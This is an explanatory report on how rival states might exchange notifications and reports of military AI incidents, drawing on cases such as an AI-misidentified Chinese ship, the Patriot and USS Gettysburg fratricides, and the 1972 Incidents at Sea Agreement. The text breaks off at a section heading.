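# Exchanging Reports of Military AI Incidents and Near Misses Between Rival States

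## What would rival states exchange, and why would they want to?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to fly drones, pick out targets and sift intelligence, and these systems sometimes fail. When one fails near another country's forces or borders, that country may take the failure for an attack. In recent years researchers have proposed that rival states tell each other about AI malfunctions, strikes on the wrong target, machines that their operators could no longer stop, and mistakes caught in time. The idea draws on Cold War agreements between navies and on industries, such as aviation, that collect reports of mistakes to prevent accidents.

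The difficulty of telling a deliberate act from an accident is older than AI. On 10 September 2025 Poland said that several Russian drones had entered its territory over many hours and that it had shot them down with help from NATO allies. Russia's defence ministry denied targeting Poland, the Associated Press (2025) reported, and Belarus, Russia's ally, said that jamming had sent some of the drones off course. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said the Kremlin wanted to test NATO's readiness, according to the Arms Control Association's *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*. President Trump thought it was possibly a mistake, the German broadcaster DW (2025) reported. Even governments on the same side disagreed about whether the flights were deliberate.

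In *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre extended the problem to autonomous weapons. They asked whether, if an autonomous system fired on a country's forces, that would be a signal from the other side's leaders or an accident. They conceded that governments have always had to guess whether a foreign captain was acting on instructions, but autonomy adds the possibility that no human intended the shot. Baptista and Chen (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, that if an AI system tampered with the network that controls nuclear weapons, or began a cyberattack on its own, American or Chinese leaders might have only minutes to judge whether their rival had ordered it.

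### The events themselves

An incident is an event in which a military AI system, or people relying on one, did something unintended that caused harm or an encounter with another force. A surveillance drone that miscalculates its position and crosses a border is an incident even if nobody fires. The definition includes people because the machine is seldom the only cause. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the US military's own list of possible causes of autonomous weapon failure includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines. An incident also does not require a malfunction. The CNAS paper describes systems that follow their programming correctly and still do something their commander would never have wanted from a human in the same position.

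The best-documented cases involve ordinary automation. In 2017 a collision off Singapore killed 10 sailors on the American destroyer USS John S. McCain. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) traces the collision partly to new touchscreen controls whose settings confused the crew.

A near miss is an event that would have become an incident had a person, a safeguard or luck not stopped it. Earlier in 2026, US forces in the Middle East prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because intelligence indicated that it was carrying components related to nuclear weapons. They called off the operation after officials determined that an AI chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the cargo. This account comes from a CNN report, relayed in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), and rests on four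 anonymous sources. One of them said the intelligence report "almost started a war".

An unintended engagement is the use of force against a target that the responsible commander did not mean to attack. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), also includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The standard example is from 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 civilians. The captain had meant to fire at a military aircraft. Shoker and colleagues add that the commander of a nearby US ship had correctly judged the aircraft to be civilian, but did not pass his assessment on because he trusted the Vincennes's Aegis air-defence system more than his own judgment. Anyone designing an incident report should keep this in mind, because a report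 limited to the ship that fired would have omitted the other commander's assessment.

Loss of control is a condition in which operators cannot direct, correct or stop a system that is still acting. A drone built to continue its mission after its radio link drops would be in this condition if its government declared a ceasefire and could not call it back. The term applies whether the drone then hits something, which would be an incident, or runs out of fuel over empty sea.

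Participants in the 2023 workshop behind Shoker and colleagues' paper could not agree on which behaviours of an AI model should count as an "incident". If two governments signed an agreement without defining the term, each would report by its own standard and might suspect the other of hiding incidents.

### Notification, report and review

"Sharing incidents" can mean quite different acts. One is notification, a fast message sent during or just after an event to prevent misreading. A state might say only that the drone is its own, that it has lost contact with it, and that it did not order what happened. According to Belarus's chief of general staff, Belarus gave a similar notice in September 2025, when it warned Poland and Lithuania of "unidentified aircraft" approaching their territory (Michigan Public, 2025). If the warning arrived as he described it, it did not convince Warsaw that the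 drones had merely strayed. It also came from Russia's ally, which could report where the drones were heading but could not speak with much authority about what Moscow had ordered.

A state that sends a notification may know very little about the incident. As the CNAS paper points out, the people who deploy a complex autonomous system may not understand what it will do in a given situation. If their link to it has failed, they may first learn of the problem from the other state's complaint. In an honest first message, the state might only be able to say that it is still finding out what happened.

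An incident report comes later and explains what happened and why, so that people can learn from it. Writing one requires an investigation, which could take months and involve logs, interviews and perhaps an attempt to reproduce the fault. In a joint review, both sides meet regularly to go through past incidents, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do for their navies under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA). Meeting lets each side question the other's account, which a written report does not allow.

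Notification, reports and reviews also have different practical requirements. Notification needs a line that someone with authority will answer at any hour. A report needs engineers to write it and security officers to clear it. A review needs officers whose governments allow them to talk. A state could reasonably accept one of these and refuse the others, so a government's support for "incident sharing" is unclear until it specifies which it means.

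### What both sides saw, and what only one side knows

How much a state reveals by reporting an incident depends heavily on whether its rival was there. An encounter incident is one that both rivals witnessed because their forces met, as when an unmanned boat cuts across a destroyer's bow or a drone comes down on the wrong side of a border. The rival already has radar tracks, video and possibly the wreckage. The CNAS paper notes that outsiders can observe how an autonomous system behaves even though they cannot inspect its code. The system's owner therefore discloses little by confirming the event. It can also explain the cause, and the rival can check at least part of that explanation against its own recordings. Staying silent has a drawback too, because the rival will supply its own explanation.

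An internal incident is an incident or near miss that only the state whose system failed knows about. Persuading states to report these would be much harder. The rival does not know there is anything to ask about, so the owner loses nothing by staying silent, while a report would reveal that the system exists, that it failed, and perhaps how to make it fail again. The rival would also have no recordings to check the report against. Shoker and colleagues observe that states are often reluctant to join security agreements that require much transparency about their capabilities. Listing one's own weapons failures is an extreme form of such transparency.

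Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have agreed to report on their own biological activities using standard forms, but the results have been discouraging. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, Puscas finds that states have submitted the forms rarely and inconsistently. Some lack trained staff, but unwillingness is the bigger and more persistent obstacle. Puscas also notes that states sometimes file wrong information without intending to cheat, because they were short of time or their agencies failed to coordinate, and that such errors can damage trust in the whole process. An exchange of AI incident reports would face the same risk, and the information in it would be more sensitive.

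The case of the Chinese ship shows how little can separate the two kinds of incident. If the US had boarded the ship, China would have known about the boarding but not about the chatbot. Because the boarding didn't happen, the mistake stayed inside the US government until people talked to CNN. To report it to Beijing, Washington would have had to admit that it nearly boarded a Chinese ship on false intelligence, and reveal something about how its analysts work. Any government would probably need a strong reason to volunteer that. But armed forces probably have far more failures in testing, training and routine work than in front of a rival, so a scheme limited to encounters would miss most of the lessons.

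### Two reasons to take part

Rival states would exchange reports partly to keep an accident from looking like an attack. They share this interest even when they share little else. After the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union both accepted that war might come, but each wanted any war to result from a deliberate decision rather than an accident or misunderstanding. Notification serves this purpose most directly. Reports and reviews may also help, though more slowly, because a government that has received several honest accounts from a rival has some basis for believing the next urgent message. The weakness is that a state would also claim a malfunction after a deliberate probe.

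The other reason is to learn from each other's failures. Shoker and colleagues point to aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity, where sharing incidents and near misses is common practice and makes new accidents less likely. Rival states, unlike hospitals, face the objection that sharing could help an adversary repair its weapons. The CNAS paper raises this problem when discussing the sharing of methods for testing military AI. If the sharing works, the adversary's systems become more reliable and therefore more effective, and a government has to weigh that against the danger of facing unreliable ones.

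Shoker and colleagues argue that states can share safety research and keep performance research to themselves, because the two are separate. They draw on the readiness of AI companies to publish safety work. The argument is convincing for chatbots, since teaching a model to refuse questions about bombs does not make it more capable. It is weaker for weapons, where the same change can improve both safety and performance. A targeting system that stops mistaking buses for tanks is safer for bus passengers and also better at destroying tanks.

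Whether a state wants to help a rival learn from a failure depends on the kind of failure. Suppose a country's early-warning software reports a missile attack that is not happening. The country wrongly identified as the attacker is in as much danger as the software's owner, so it has strong reason to want the fault repaired. The same is true of faults that cause drones to stray across borders. But a rival benefits when faults that matter mainly in battle go unrepaired, and an exchange is unlikely to change that.

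Competition also gives rivals a reason to exchange reports, though a speculative one. The CNAS paper describes a "race to the bottom" in which each side cuts its testing short because it fears the other will field its systems first. Credible news that the other side's systems are failing too might ease that fear, and would give officers who want more testing evidence for their case. It might equally tempt a government to exploit the weakness while it lasts.

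### Where the idea comes from

Diplomats would class this exchange as a confidence-building measure, a step, often not legally binding, by which states reduce the risk of war through information, notice or contact. The UN usually describes such measures, in wording Puscas quotes, as "planned procedures to prevent hostilities, to avert escalation, to reduce military tension" and to build trust. They differ from arms control, in which states give up weapons or some uses of them. Confidence-building measures fall into four broad groups: sharing information (which includes incident reports), admitting inspectors or observers, setting rules for how forces behave when they meet, and limiting military activity.

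Confidence-building measures took shape in the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline between their leaders in 1963 and signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. In 1975, 35 states agreed at Helsinki to voluntarily notify each other of major military activities, exchange information about them and invite observers. The term entered diplomatic language with that agreement. Results since then have been mixed. Border agreements between India and China did not prevent the clashes of 2020, but the soldiers mostly kept to a commitment to avoid firearms, which probably kept the death toll down, according to the CNAS paper.

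In February 2020, Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, called for confidence-building measures between China and the United States that would include military AI, and cited INCSEA as an example. Horowitz and Scharre's January 2021 proposal for an "international autonomous incidents agreement" also drew on INCSEA and dealt mainly with encounters between machines and a rival's forces. Proposals for fuller reporting began with a 2023 workshop that OpenAI's geopolitics team hosted with a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Participants listed incident sharing as a separate measure from crisis hotlines and extended it to near misses. They focused on general-purpose models built by companies, and much of their discussion concerned those companies. Governments took up the subject at a UNIDIR meeting in May 2024. Puscas records that the options for cooperation included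 incident reporting and a way to signal that a system was behaving unexpectedly.

Older forms of restraint have weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that worry about AI has nonetheless created momentum for cooperation outside traditional arms control. In September 2026, American and Chinese experts proposed measures including a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. A hotline would carry notifications, but it would not oblige either government to explain afterwards what had gone wrong or to mention failures that the other never saw.

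## What kinds of failure would the reports describe?

### The Chinese cargo ship

The near miss with the Chinese ship is the clearest public example of a modern AI failure that could have brought two nuclear-armed states into conflict. CNN first reported it on 18 September 2026, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). That spring, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot about the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and wrongly identified the ship's cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme.

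The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. The familiar format apparently made the analysis look like any other intelligence product, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an article for a shipping news site. Armed personnel got ready to board the ship, and military aircraft took off. The operation stopped only because officials looked more closely at the report just before the planned start and found that the analyst had produced it with AI.

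The chatbot was serving as a decision-support system, software that analyses information or recommends actions to people, who then decide. It controlled no weapon and did not act against anyone's instructions. The danger was that people further up the chain acted on its answer without knowing its source. The analyst knew that a chatbot was involved, but officials planning the boarding learned this only when they dug into the report. Schuler also relays CNN's finding that different military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying the output. The second look may therefore have depended on the diligence of whoever happened to take it. An incident report on this case would be most useful if it explained what prompted the second look, so that other armed forces could copy it.

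CNN's four sources were all anonymous, and the long extract from its report in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) shows that they did not all vouch for every detail. All four said the military planned to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two, along with another source, said aircraft were in the air. Only one source, who also called the intelligence "entirely false", made the remark about almost starting a war. That remark is a judgment about what would have happened next. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. It is reasonable to believe that an operation was under way, but how close it came to a boarding is less certain.

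The Pentagon neither confirmed nor denied the story. Schuler writes that the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, but Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) reports that they declined to comment. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had not answered a separate request when The Straits Times published its story.

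Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to let inspectors general investigate. Their letter relied on press reports and did not independently establish what had happened, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). They also wanted investigators to find out whether other significant failures in AI-assisted targeting had stayed secret, which suggests that even senators who oversee intelligence and defence did not know. If a government has not told its own legislature about such failures, it is unlikely to report them to a rival.

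On 21 September, a New York Times reporter raised the case with Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, who replied that he was not aware of it, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 21, 2026*. His answer is weak evidence that Washington had never told Beijing, because he was speaking on the day China announced a state visit by President Xi to the United States, and he deflected several other awkward questions at the same briefing. He also might not have known what one military had told the other.

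No public account shows that the United States told China about the near miss before CNN published the story. The Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?", Huxiu, 2026) notes that the two governments announced a planned channel for AI incidents eight days after CNN's story, and that neither had publicly linked the announcement to the story.

China could still have noticed part of the operation. Chinese companies were using AI and satellite images to track American troops and equipment during the Iran war, according to OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Expose U.S. Military Movements During Iran Conflict* (2026), an AI-generated entry in that organisation's monitor of AI incidents. An earlier entry, OECD's *Chinese AI Startup Publishes Satellite Intelligence on US Military in Middle East* (2026), describes how one startup, MizarVision, published images of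 US forces in near real time. If companies could do this, the Chinese military could plausibly have detected aircraft heading towards a Chinese ship. But it could not have detected the chatbot's mistake, so if it had watched the aircraft approach and then turn back, it would have had to guess why they did either.

Within days, people were also retelling the story inaccurately. In the ministry's transcript, a reporter asks about a Chinese vessel moving "military components" to the Middle East, but CNN had described alleged nuclear components on a ship already there. Huxiu says the cargo was going to Iran and credits a senior analyst with stopping the operation. According to The Straits Times, CNN did not specify the ship's destination, and the extract on Slashdot credits only "officials". Even a short official account would have given Beijing more reliable information.

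### The school in Minab

The senators' letter also cited a US missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in late February 2026. The attack killed an estimated 120 children, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. If no commander meant to hit a school, this was an unintended engagement. AI's role in the strike is disputed.

The senators pointed to reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data. Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans instead in interviews for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators found two central failures: someone missed a note from an intelligence analyst, and computer systems did not exchange information. According to Air Force Times, people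 briefed on preliminary findings said Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from old intelligence that did not show the school.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People can fail to update a database, and software can then help turn an old entry into a target faster than anyone checks it. Air Force Times reports that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign. That is an average of at least one every 86 seconds. The figure shows how much checking the campaign required, but it doesn't prove that nobody had time to do it, because many teams can check targets at once and some targets were probably chosen long before the war.

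Iran knew immediately that a missile had hit a school, but could not tell from the wreckage whether the cause was old data, faulty software or a deliberate choice. The dispute also shows why the wording of an agreement matters. If states had to report only failures "caused by AI", Washington could argue that Minab did not qualify, but Minab would be harder to leave out if they had to report any failure in which AI contributed to the decision.

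### Patriot missiles in Iraq, 2003

The most thorough public investigations concern older automation. The Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, and the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which did so in 2024, used conventional combat software, which follows rules written by engineers. Modern AI instead learns patterns from data. These cases still matter because AI does not remove the problem of having only seconds to decide whether to trust a machine's identification of something the operators cannot see.

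Patriot is an American air-defence system. Its radar tracks objects, its computers classify them, and operators see the results as icons on a screen. It also exchanges coded signals with friendly aircraft, a method called identification friend or foe, according to MIT Technology Review. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries misidentified and shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. A Patriot also mistakenly tracked an American F-16, which attacked the radar in response. The same batteries appear to have destroyed nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

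Nine missiles and two friendly aircraft would make 11 engagements, so 18% would be fratricide (attacks on one's own side). The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gave the same rate and called it unacceptable.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence secretary, investigated and published a summary of its classified report (Defense Science Board, 2005). According to SpaceNews, the board concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that operators should have played a larger part in choosing targets. It also found that the identification systems performed poorly and that the military could not combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other battlefield sensors.

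For 12 years, the Army had trained Patriot control officers mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had faded, according to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Giving such operators more authority, as the board recommended, would have helped only if the Army had also retrained them.

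The board found that the fault was "not exactly a surprise". According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, it was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a lasting repair. This weakens the hope that rival states would learn from each other's reports. The US military had its own evidence of the fault and strong reason to protect its own pilots, yet it did not fix the problem. A report from a foreign military would probably have had even less effect.

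Iraqi forces might have seen an aircraft fall, but they would not have known why an American battery had fired. Once the board published its summary, any government could read the main causes. The United States had in effect given its rivals an incident report while keeping the technical detail secret.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

The Gettysburg uses a later version of Aegis, the air-defence system that the Vincennes carried in 1988. Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser was in the Red Sea with the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, during operations against the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. Within about a minute it fired one missile at each of two F/A-18 Super Hornets from the carrier. The first missile hit, and both crew members ejected and survived. In the other jet, one of the crew had a hand on the ejection handle but waited one more second, and the missile passed one or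 two plane lengths behind them. The ship had also targeted a third Super Hornet as a possible threat but did not fire, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*.

The first clear warning from outside the cruiser came from a legal officer in the strike group, who noticed friendly markings on a contact that others had been treating as an incoming anti-ship missile. Soon afterwards someone said over the radio circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that commanders recognised the danger too late to use "Bittersweet", the Navy's code word for possible friendly fire.

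The Navy published its findings on the Gettysburg on 4 December 2025, together with investigations of other mishaps from the same deployment, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). In a summary carried by SeaWaves, the Navy blamed too few opportunities for the cruiser to train with the rest of the group, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, which roughly means people challenging a decision they think is wrong. Air Force Times also mentions failed equipment. The problem the Navy described was wider than a bad label on a screen, and a report limited to the ship's software would have missed most of it.

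Rivals knew about this incident almost at once because the United States announced it. Central Command acknowledged that the Gettysburg had "mistakenly fired on and hit" the jet and said that an investigation was under way, as Janes reported. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, quoted a Chinese military expert who thought that pressure from the Houthis had probably reduced American combat efficiency and led to more errors. Governments have some reason to fear that admitting a mistake will make them look weak, but the United States admitted this one anyway and published a full explanation almost a year later.

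### Drones and boats in 2025 and 2026

Much less is public about failures of autonomous drones and vessels, the machines most likely to meet a rival's forces without a crew on board. In June 2025 the US Navy cut short a test off California after an unmanned vessel flipped a support boat. The Navy asked the Coast Guard and local harbour patrols to help rescue a tugboat captain from the water, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. The accident alone does not show that AI was at fault, because a person can steer an uncrewed boat remotely.

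A rival would probably have learned about this accident only from the press. If a similar vessel capsized a Chinese coast guard boat in the South China Sea, that would be an encounter incident, with a foreign sailor in the water and no American there to apologise. The Chinese crew would see what the vessel did, but they would need the Americans to tell them whether a person had been steering it.

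Failures are even harder to identify in war, as the dispute over the Russian drones in Poland showed. When a drone crashes at the front, its operators may be unable to tell a software fault from jamming, enemy fire or their own mistake. Neither side has much reason to publish what it learns. The public record therefore probably omits most military drone failures, and any estimate of their frequency based on the few that reporters have uncovered would be unreliable.

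The record is also mostly American. The US military publishes some of its investigations, its officials talk to reporters, and senators write letters that become public. Russia and China disclose much less about their own forces. The shortage of known Chinese failures is no reason to think Chinese systems are more reliable. Washington might learn more than Beijing from an exchange, at least at first.

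### Causes that recur

Misidentification appears in most of these cases. A chatbot misidentified a ship's cargo, and both Patriot batteries and the Gettysburg's crew mistook friendly jets for threats. Often somebody else had better information. An analyst had written a note about the site in Minab, and a legal officer outside the Gettysburg noticed the friendly markings. In Iraq, the military had other sensors but could not combine their data with the Patriot's. An investigator should ask who had better information and why it did not reach the person making the decision. A rival can see a missile launch or an approaching aircraft but not the misidentification behind it, so it is likely to assume that its opponent knew what it was aiming at.

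Overtrust is a readiness to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The clearest example is the commander near the Vincennes who trusted Aegis over his own correct judgment. In the ship case, officials may instead have trusted a familiar type of document without realising that a chatbot had helped write it. Hindsight makes overtrust look more foolish than it was. A crew that doubts every warning may lose its ship to a real missile, and the Patriot operators faced real ballistic missiles as well as friendly jets. A rival would see almost no sign of overtrust, because it lies in what people believed at the time. The reporting state could find it only by interviewing those people, who would have to be willing to admit that they had not checked.

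The Patriot and Gettysburg shootings happened partly because crews met conditions unlike those in testing or training and had practised too little for them. Software can also fail in unfamiliar conditions. According to a US official cited by the technology news site Fudzilla, one targeting algorithm was right only about 25% of the time when it performed poorly. The official called it "brittle", meaning that it could not adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. Training an algorithm mostly on one type of image, or on images from one viewpoint, can cause this problem. Driverless-car developers can respond by collecting more data, but armed forces may have few images of an enemy's equipment from the angles they need.

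A rival might notice a failure of this kind in the field, though not in a laboratory. It might see a drone behave strangely in fog or near decoys, and after several encounters it might work out the pattern. It could even do so before the drone's owner, because the owner may lose the drones that fail.

There is less evidence for loss of communications than for the other causes, because the Polish case is disputed. But it is the cause a rival is most likely to see, since a drone that loses its link or its navigation signal can end up over the wrong country. The rival may also have jammed the drone. It would then know about the jamming when the owner did not, and would more readily believe the owner's honest statement that it had lost contact.

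The last cause is interaction between two automated forces, each reacting to the other. No case described here involves two rivals. The nearest is from 2003, when the operators of the Patriot battery misidentified an American F-16 and tracked it by radar, and the pilot responded by attacking the battery. Each side's response made some sense given what its instruments showed. Both belonged to the same military, so investigators could compare the battery's records with the jet's. If the battery had been Chinese, each government would have had half the evidence and a reason to blame the other. They could have established the sequence of events only through a joint review of both sets of records.

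## What did the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement exchange, and did it work?

In May 1973 American and Soviet admirals met in Washington for the first of the yearly joint reviews that INCSEA required. Both Zhou Bo and the CNAS paper offered the agreement as a model for military AI.

### Collisions and mock attacks

Through the 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped one another on purpose, aircraft made close passes and crews staged mock attacks, according to Pedrozo (2012) in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*. Spying caused some of this. Soviet intelligence ships disguised as trawlers manoeuvred aggressively to get a better look at American aircraft carriers, according to McKinney's (2019) review of David Winkler's history *Incidents at Sea*.

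In 1967 American and Soviet warships collided in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. The collisions caused only dents and damaged guardrails, but the political reaction was much more serious (Griffiths 2010, *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building*). Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, said that future guidance to American captains should include the possible use of weapons. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the Soviet Navy's commander, replied that it was not hard to imagine what might happen if warships began shooting whenever they collided.

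In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making another close pass of the carrier USS Essex, killing its whole crew. Nobody had fired at it, but Soviet commanders who knew only that they had lost an aircraft beside an American carrier could easily have suspected a missile.

The United States had proposed talks that March, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, think fear of escalation was probably the main reason. Earlier confrontations had mostly involved small numbers of aircraft, whose pilots took constant direction from the ground. Ships were harder to control from a distance, and a clash between two of them could draw in others nearby before Moscow or Washington could intervene. In 1970 the Soviet Navy held an exercise with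 more than 200 ships, which showed how crowded the sea could become. Soviet intelligence ships had also begun working off the American coasts, where they were as vulnerable to harassment as American ones near the Soviet Union.

A Soviet interpreter privately gave another reason Moscow wanted rules. Soviet naval leaders worried that some of their young captains lacked the maturity or skill to handle ships so close to Americans. A government that doubts its own autonomous weapons might want rules for the same reason, even if it would never say so publicly.

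### Why naval officers did the talking

The State Department raised the subject with the Soviet foreign ministry in 1968, but the navies then took over the negotiations. John Warner, the civilian Under Secretary of the Navy, led the American side, and naval staffs reached agreement in only two nine-day sessions, in October 1971 and May 1972. Smith, in *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes the speed to practical discussion and to the negotiators' success in avoiding political attention.

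Griffiths adds that sailors of all countries share a professional culture that makes it easier to be frank. He cites a State Department adviser who sat in on a later meeting about a serious incident and was "utterly amazed" at how openly the officers talked. The Soviet Navy also had a selfish motive. It was the only Soviet service with a formal relationship of this kind with an American counterpart, and Redden and Saunders suggest that this raised its standing when the services competed for money.

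The White House still decided what the American officers could discuss. In February 1971 the National Security Council ordered a study to prepare for the talks, with particular attention to "military and intelligence factors" (*National Security Study Memorandum 119*, 1971). Warner's instructions for the Moscow round did not let him negotiate about encounters between aircraft, which the Soviets wanted to cover. When he asked for permission to do so, Sonnenfeldt (1971) responded in a White House memo, *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks*. He supported more talks but wanted to be sure that the American position would protect "our operational and intelligence interests".

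The Americans seem to have compromised, because the final agreement requires pilots to be careful when approaching the other side's aircraft as well as its ships. So the officers had real freedom, but within limits that intelligence agencies had helped to set. Talks about AI failures would probably work the same way, and the limits would probably be tighter.

### What the agreement requires

Most of the agreement consists of rules of conduct. Article II requires captains to observe the international collision regulations, known as the Rules of the Road. Article III requires them to stay well clear of the other side's ships and not to hinder its formations or its carriers while they launch aircraft. Ships on surveillance must keep a safe distance and avoid "embarrassing or endangering" the ships they are watching. Nobody may simulate an attack by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes,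 or shine a light on the other ship's bridge. Article IV gives aircraft commanders similar duties and bans aerobatics over ships.

The rest of the agreement covers four ways of sharing information. During an encounter, ships use agreed signals to show what they are about to do, such as launch aircraft. Under Article VI, each side warns mariners and pilots by radio before dangerous activities on the high seas, normally at least three to five days ahead. These warnings go to everyone, not just the rival.

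Article VII comes closest to an exchange of incident reports. It obliges each side to share "appropriate information concerning instances of collision, incidents which result in damage", and other incidents at sea between their ships and aircraft. The US Navy gives its information to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington (the officer who represents his navy at the embassy), and the Soviet Navy gives its information to the American attaché in Moscow. Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, reproduces this wording. Article IX requires the two sides to meet every year to review how the agreement is working.

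Article VII is loosely worded. Each navy decides what is "appropriate". The article sets no deadline and does not require either navy to explain why an incident happened. No outside body settles disagreements. A navy could comply by sending the time and place of a collision and blaming the other captain. The loose wording may have helped the agreement survive, since neither side had to share anything it wanted to keep secret, but an engineer would learn very little about a failure from such a report.

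Going through the attachés was also too slow for notification during an encounter. The captains had to notify each other directly by radio, flags and lights, which worked because each ship had a captain on the bridge.

### The Harlan County complaint, 1980

A complaint from 1980 shows how the parts of the agreement worked together. That spring, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy sent the landing ship USS Harlan County to the Barents Sea to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises. According to Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, the United States counted six violations of the agreement by Soviet ships and aircraft between 11 and 18 April. Navy officials in Washington protested to the Soviet naval attaché, Rear Admiral Sakulkin. Two more incidents followed, on 20 and 26 April.

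The annual review was due to begin in Moscow on 12 May, and the head of the US Navy, Admiral Thomas Hayward, considered postponing it. Pentagon officials had already thought about delaying it or moving it to neutral Vienna because of Afghanistan. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against both. If the Americans stayed away, the Soviets could say that the agreement had been breached and would have to be renegotiated. He added that the review was where a navy was supposed to seek redress for violations, so the violations were a reason to attend. Cifrino won the argument, and the delegation raised the Harlan County incidents in Moscow. The Americans turned down lavish outings to show their displeasure about Afghanistan, and the Soviet officers kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded anyone.

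Winkler does not record what the Soviets said about the ship itself. The outcome of a later complaint is better known. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, KAL 007, and Soviet ships then interfered with American and Japanese recovery work in the Sea of Japan. The United States protested under the agreement. According to Winkler's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016), Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that the Soviets stopped after the Americans told them to "cut it out". Another American admiral said that the Soviets discussed their conduct very openly at the 1984 review.

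In both cases the state that complained was the one whose forces had suffered. Article VII lets a navy report its own mistakes, but in the documented cases states mostly used it to accuse the other side. Governments have good reason to make accusations, but an exchange about AI failures would depend on them admitting their own faults, and INCSEA offers much less evidence that they would.

### Practices that changed

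The best evidence that the meetings mattered comes from a news conference by US Navy Secretary John Lehman three weeks after the 1983 review. When a type of Soviet harassment began to form a pattern, he said, the Americans raised it at the next annual meeting "and those practices stopped". The Soviets had also complained about how American fighters joined up with Soviet bombers flying towards American exercises. The US Navy discussed it with them and changed its procedures.

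Lehman gave only one side's account, with no dates or numbers. But he had little reason to flatter Moscow or to volunteer that his own pilots had changed their behavior after a Soviet complaint. The exchange he described was also more useful than a list of violations because it dealt with patterns. A single bad pass could be one pilot's poor judgment, but several similar ones suggest orders or habits, which senior officers can change. A yearly meeting is a good place to notice them.

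The meetings seem to have worked partly because the Americans did not use them to spy. Before the first review, Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel told his delegation to take no interest "whatsoever in any kinds of secrets" and not even to look as if they were trying to find anything out. The delegations could discuss a close pass without revealing secrets, since both crews had seen it. Weinel's order would be hard to follow in a meeting about why a drone's software had mistaken a fishing boat for a warship, because the answer would be sensitive.

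That first review also led to a protocol, signed on 22 May 1973, in which each side promised not to simulate attacks on the other's non-military ships. The quick amendment is encouraging for anyone who wants to start with a narrow agreement and widen it.

### From 100 incidents a year to 40

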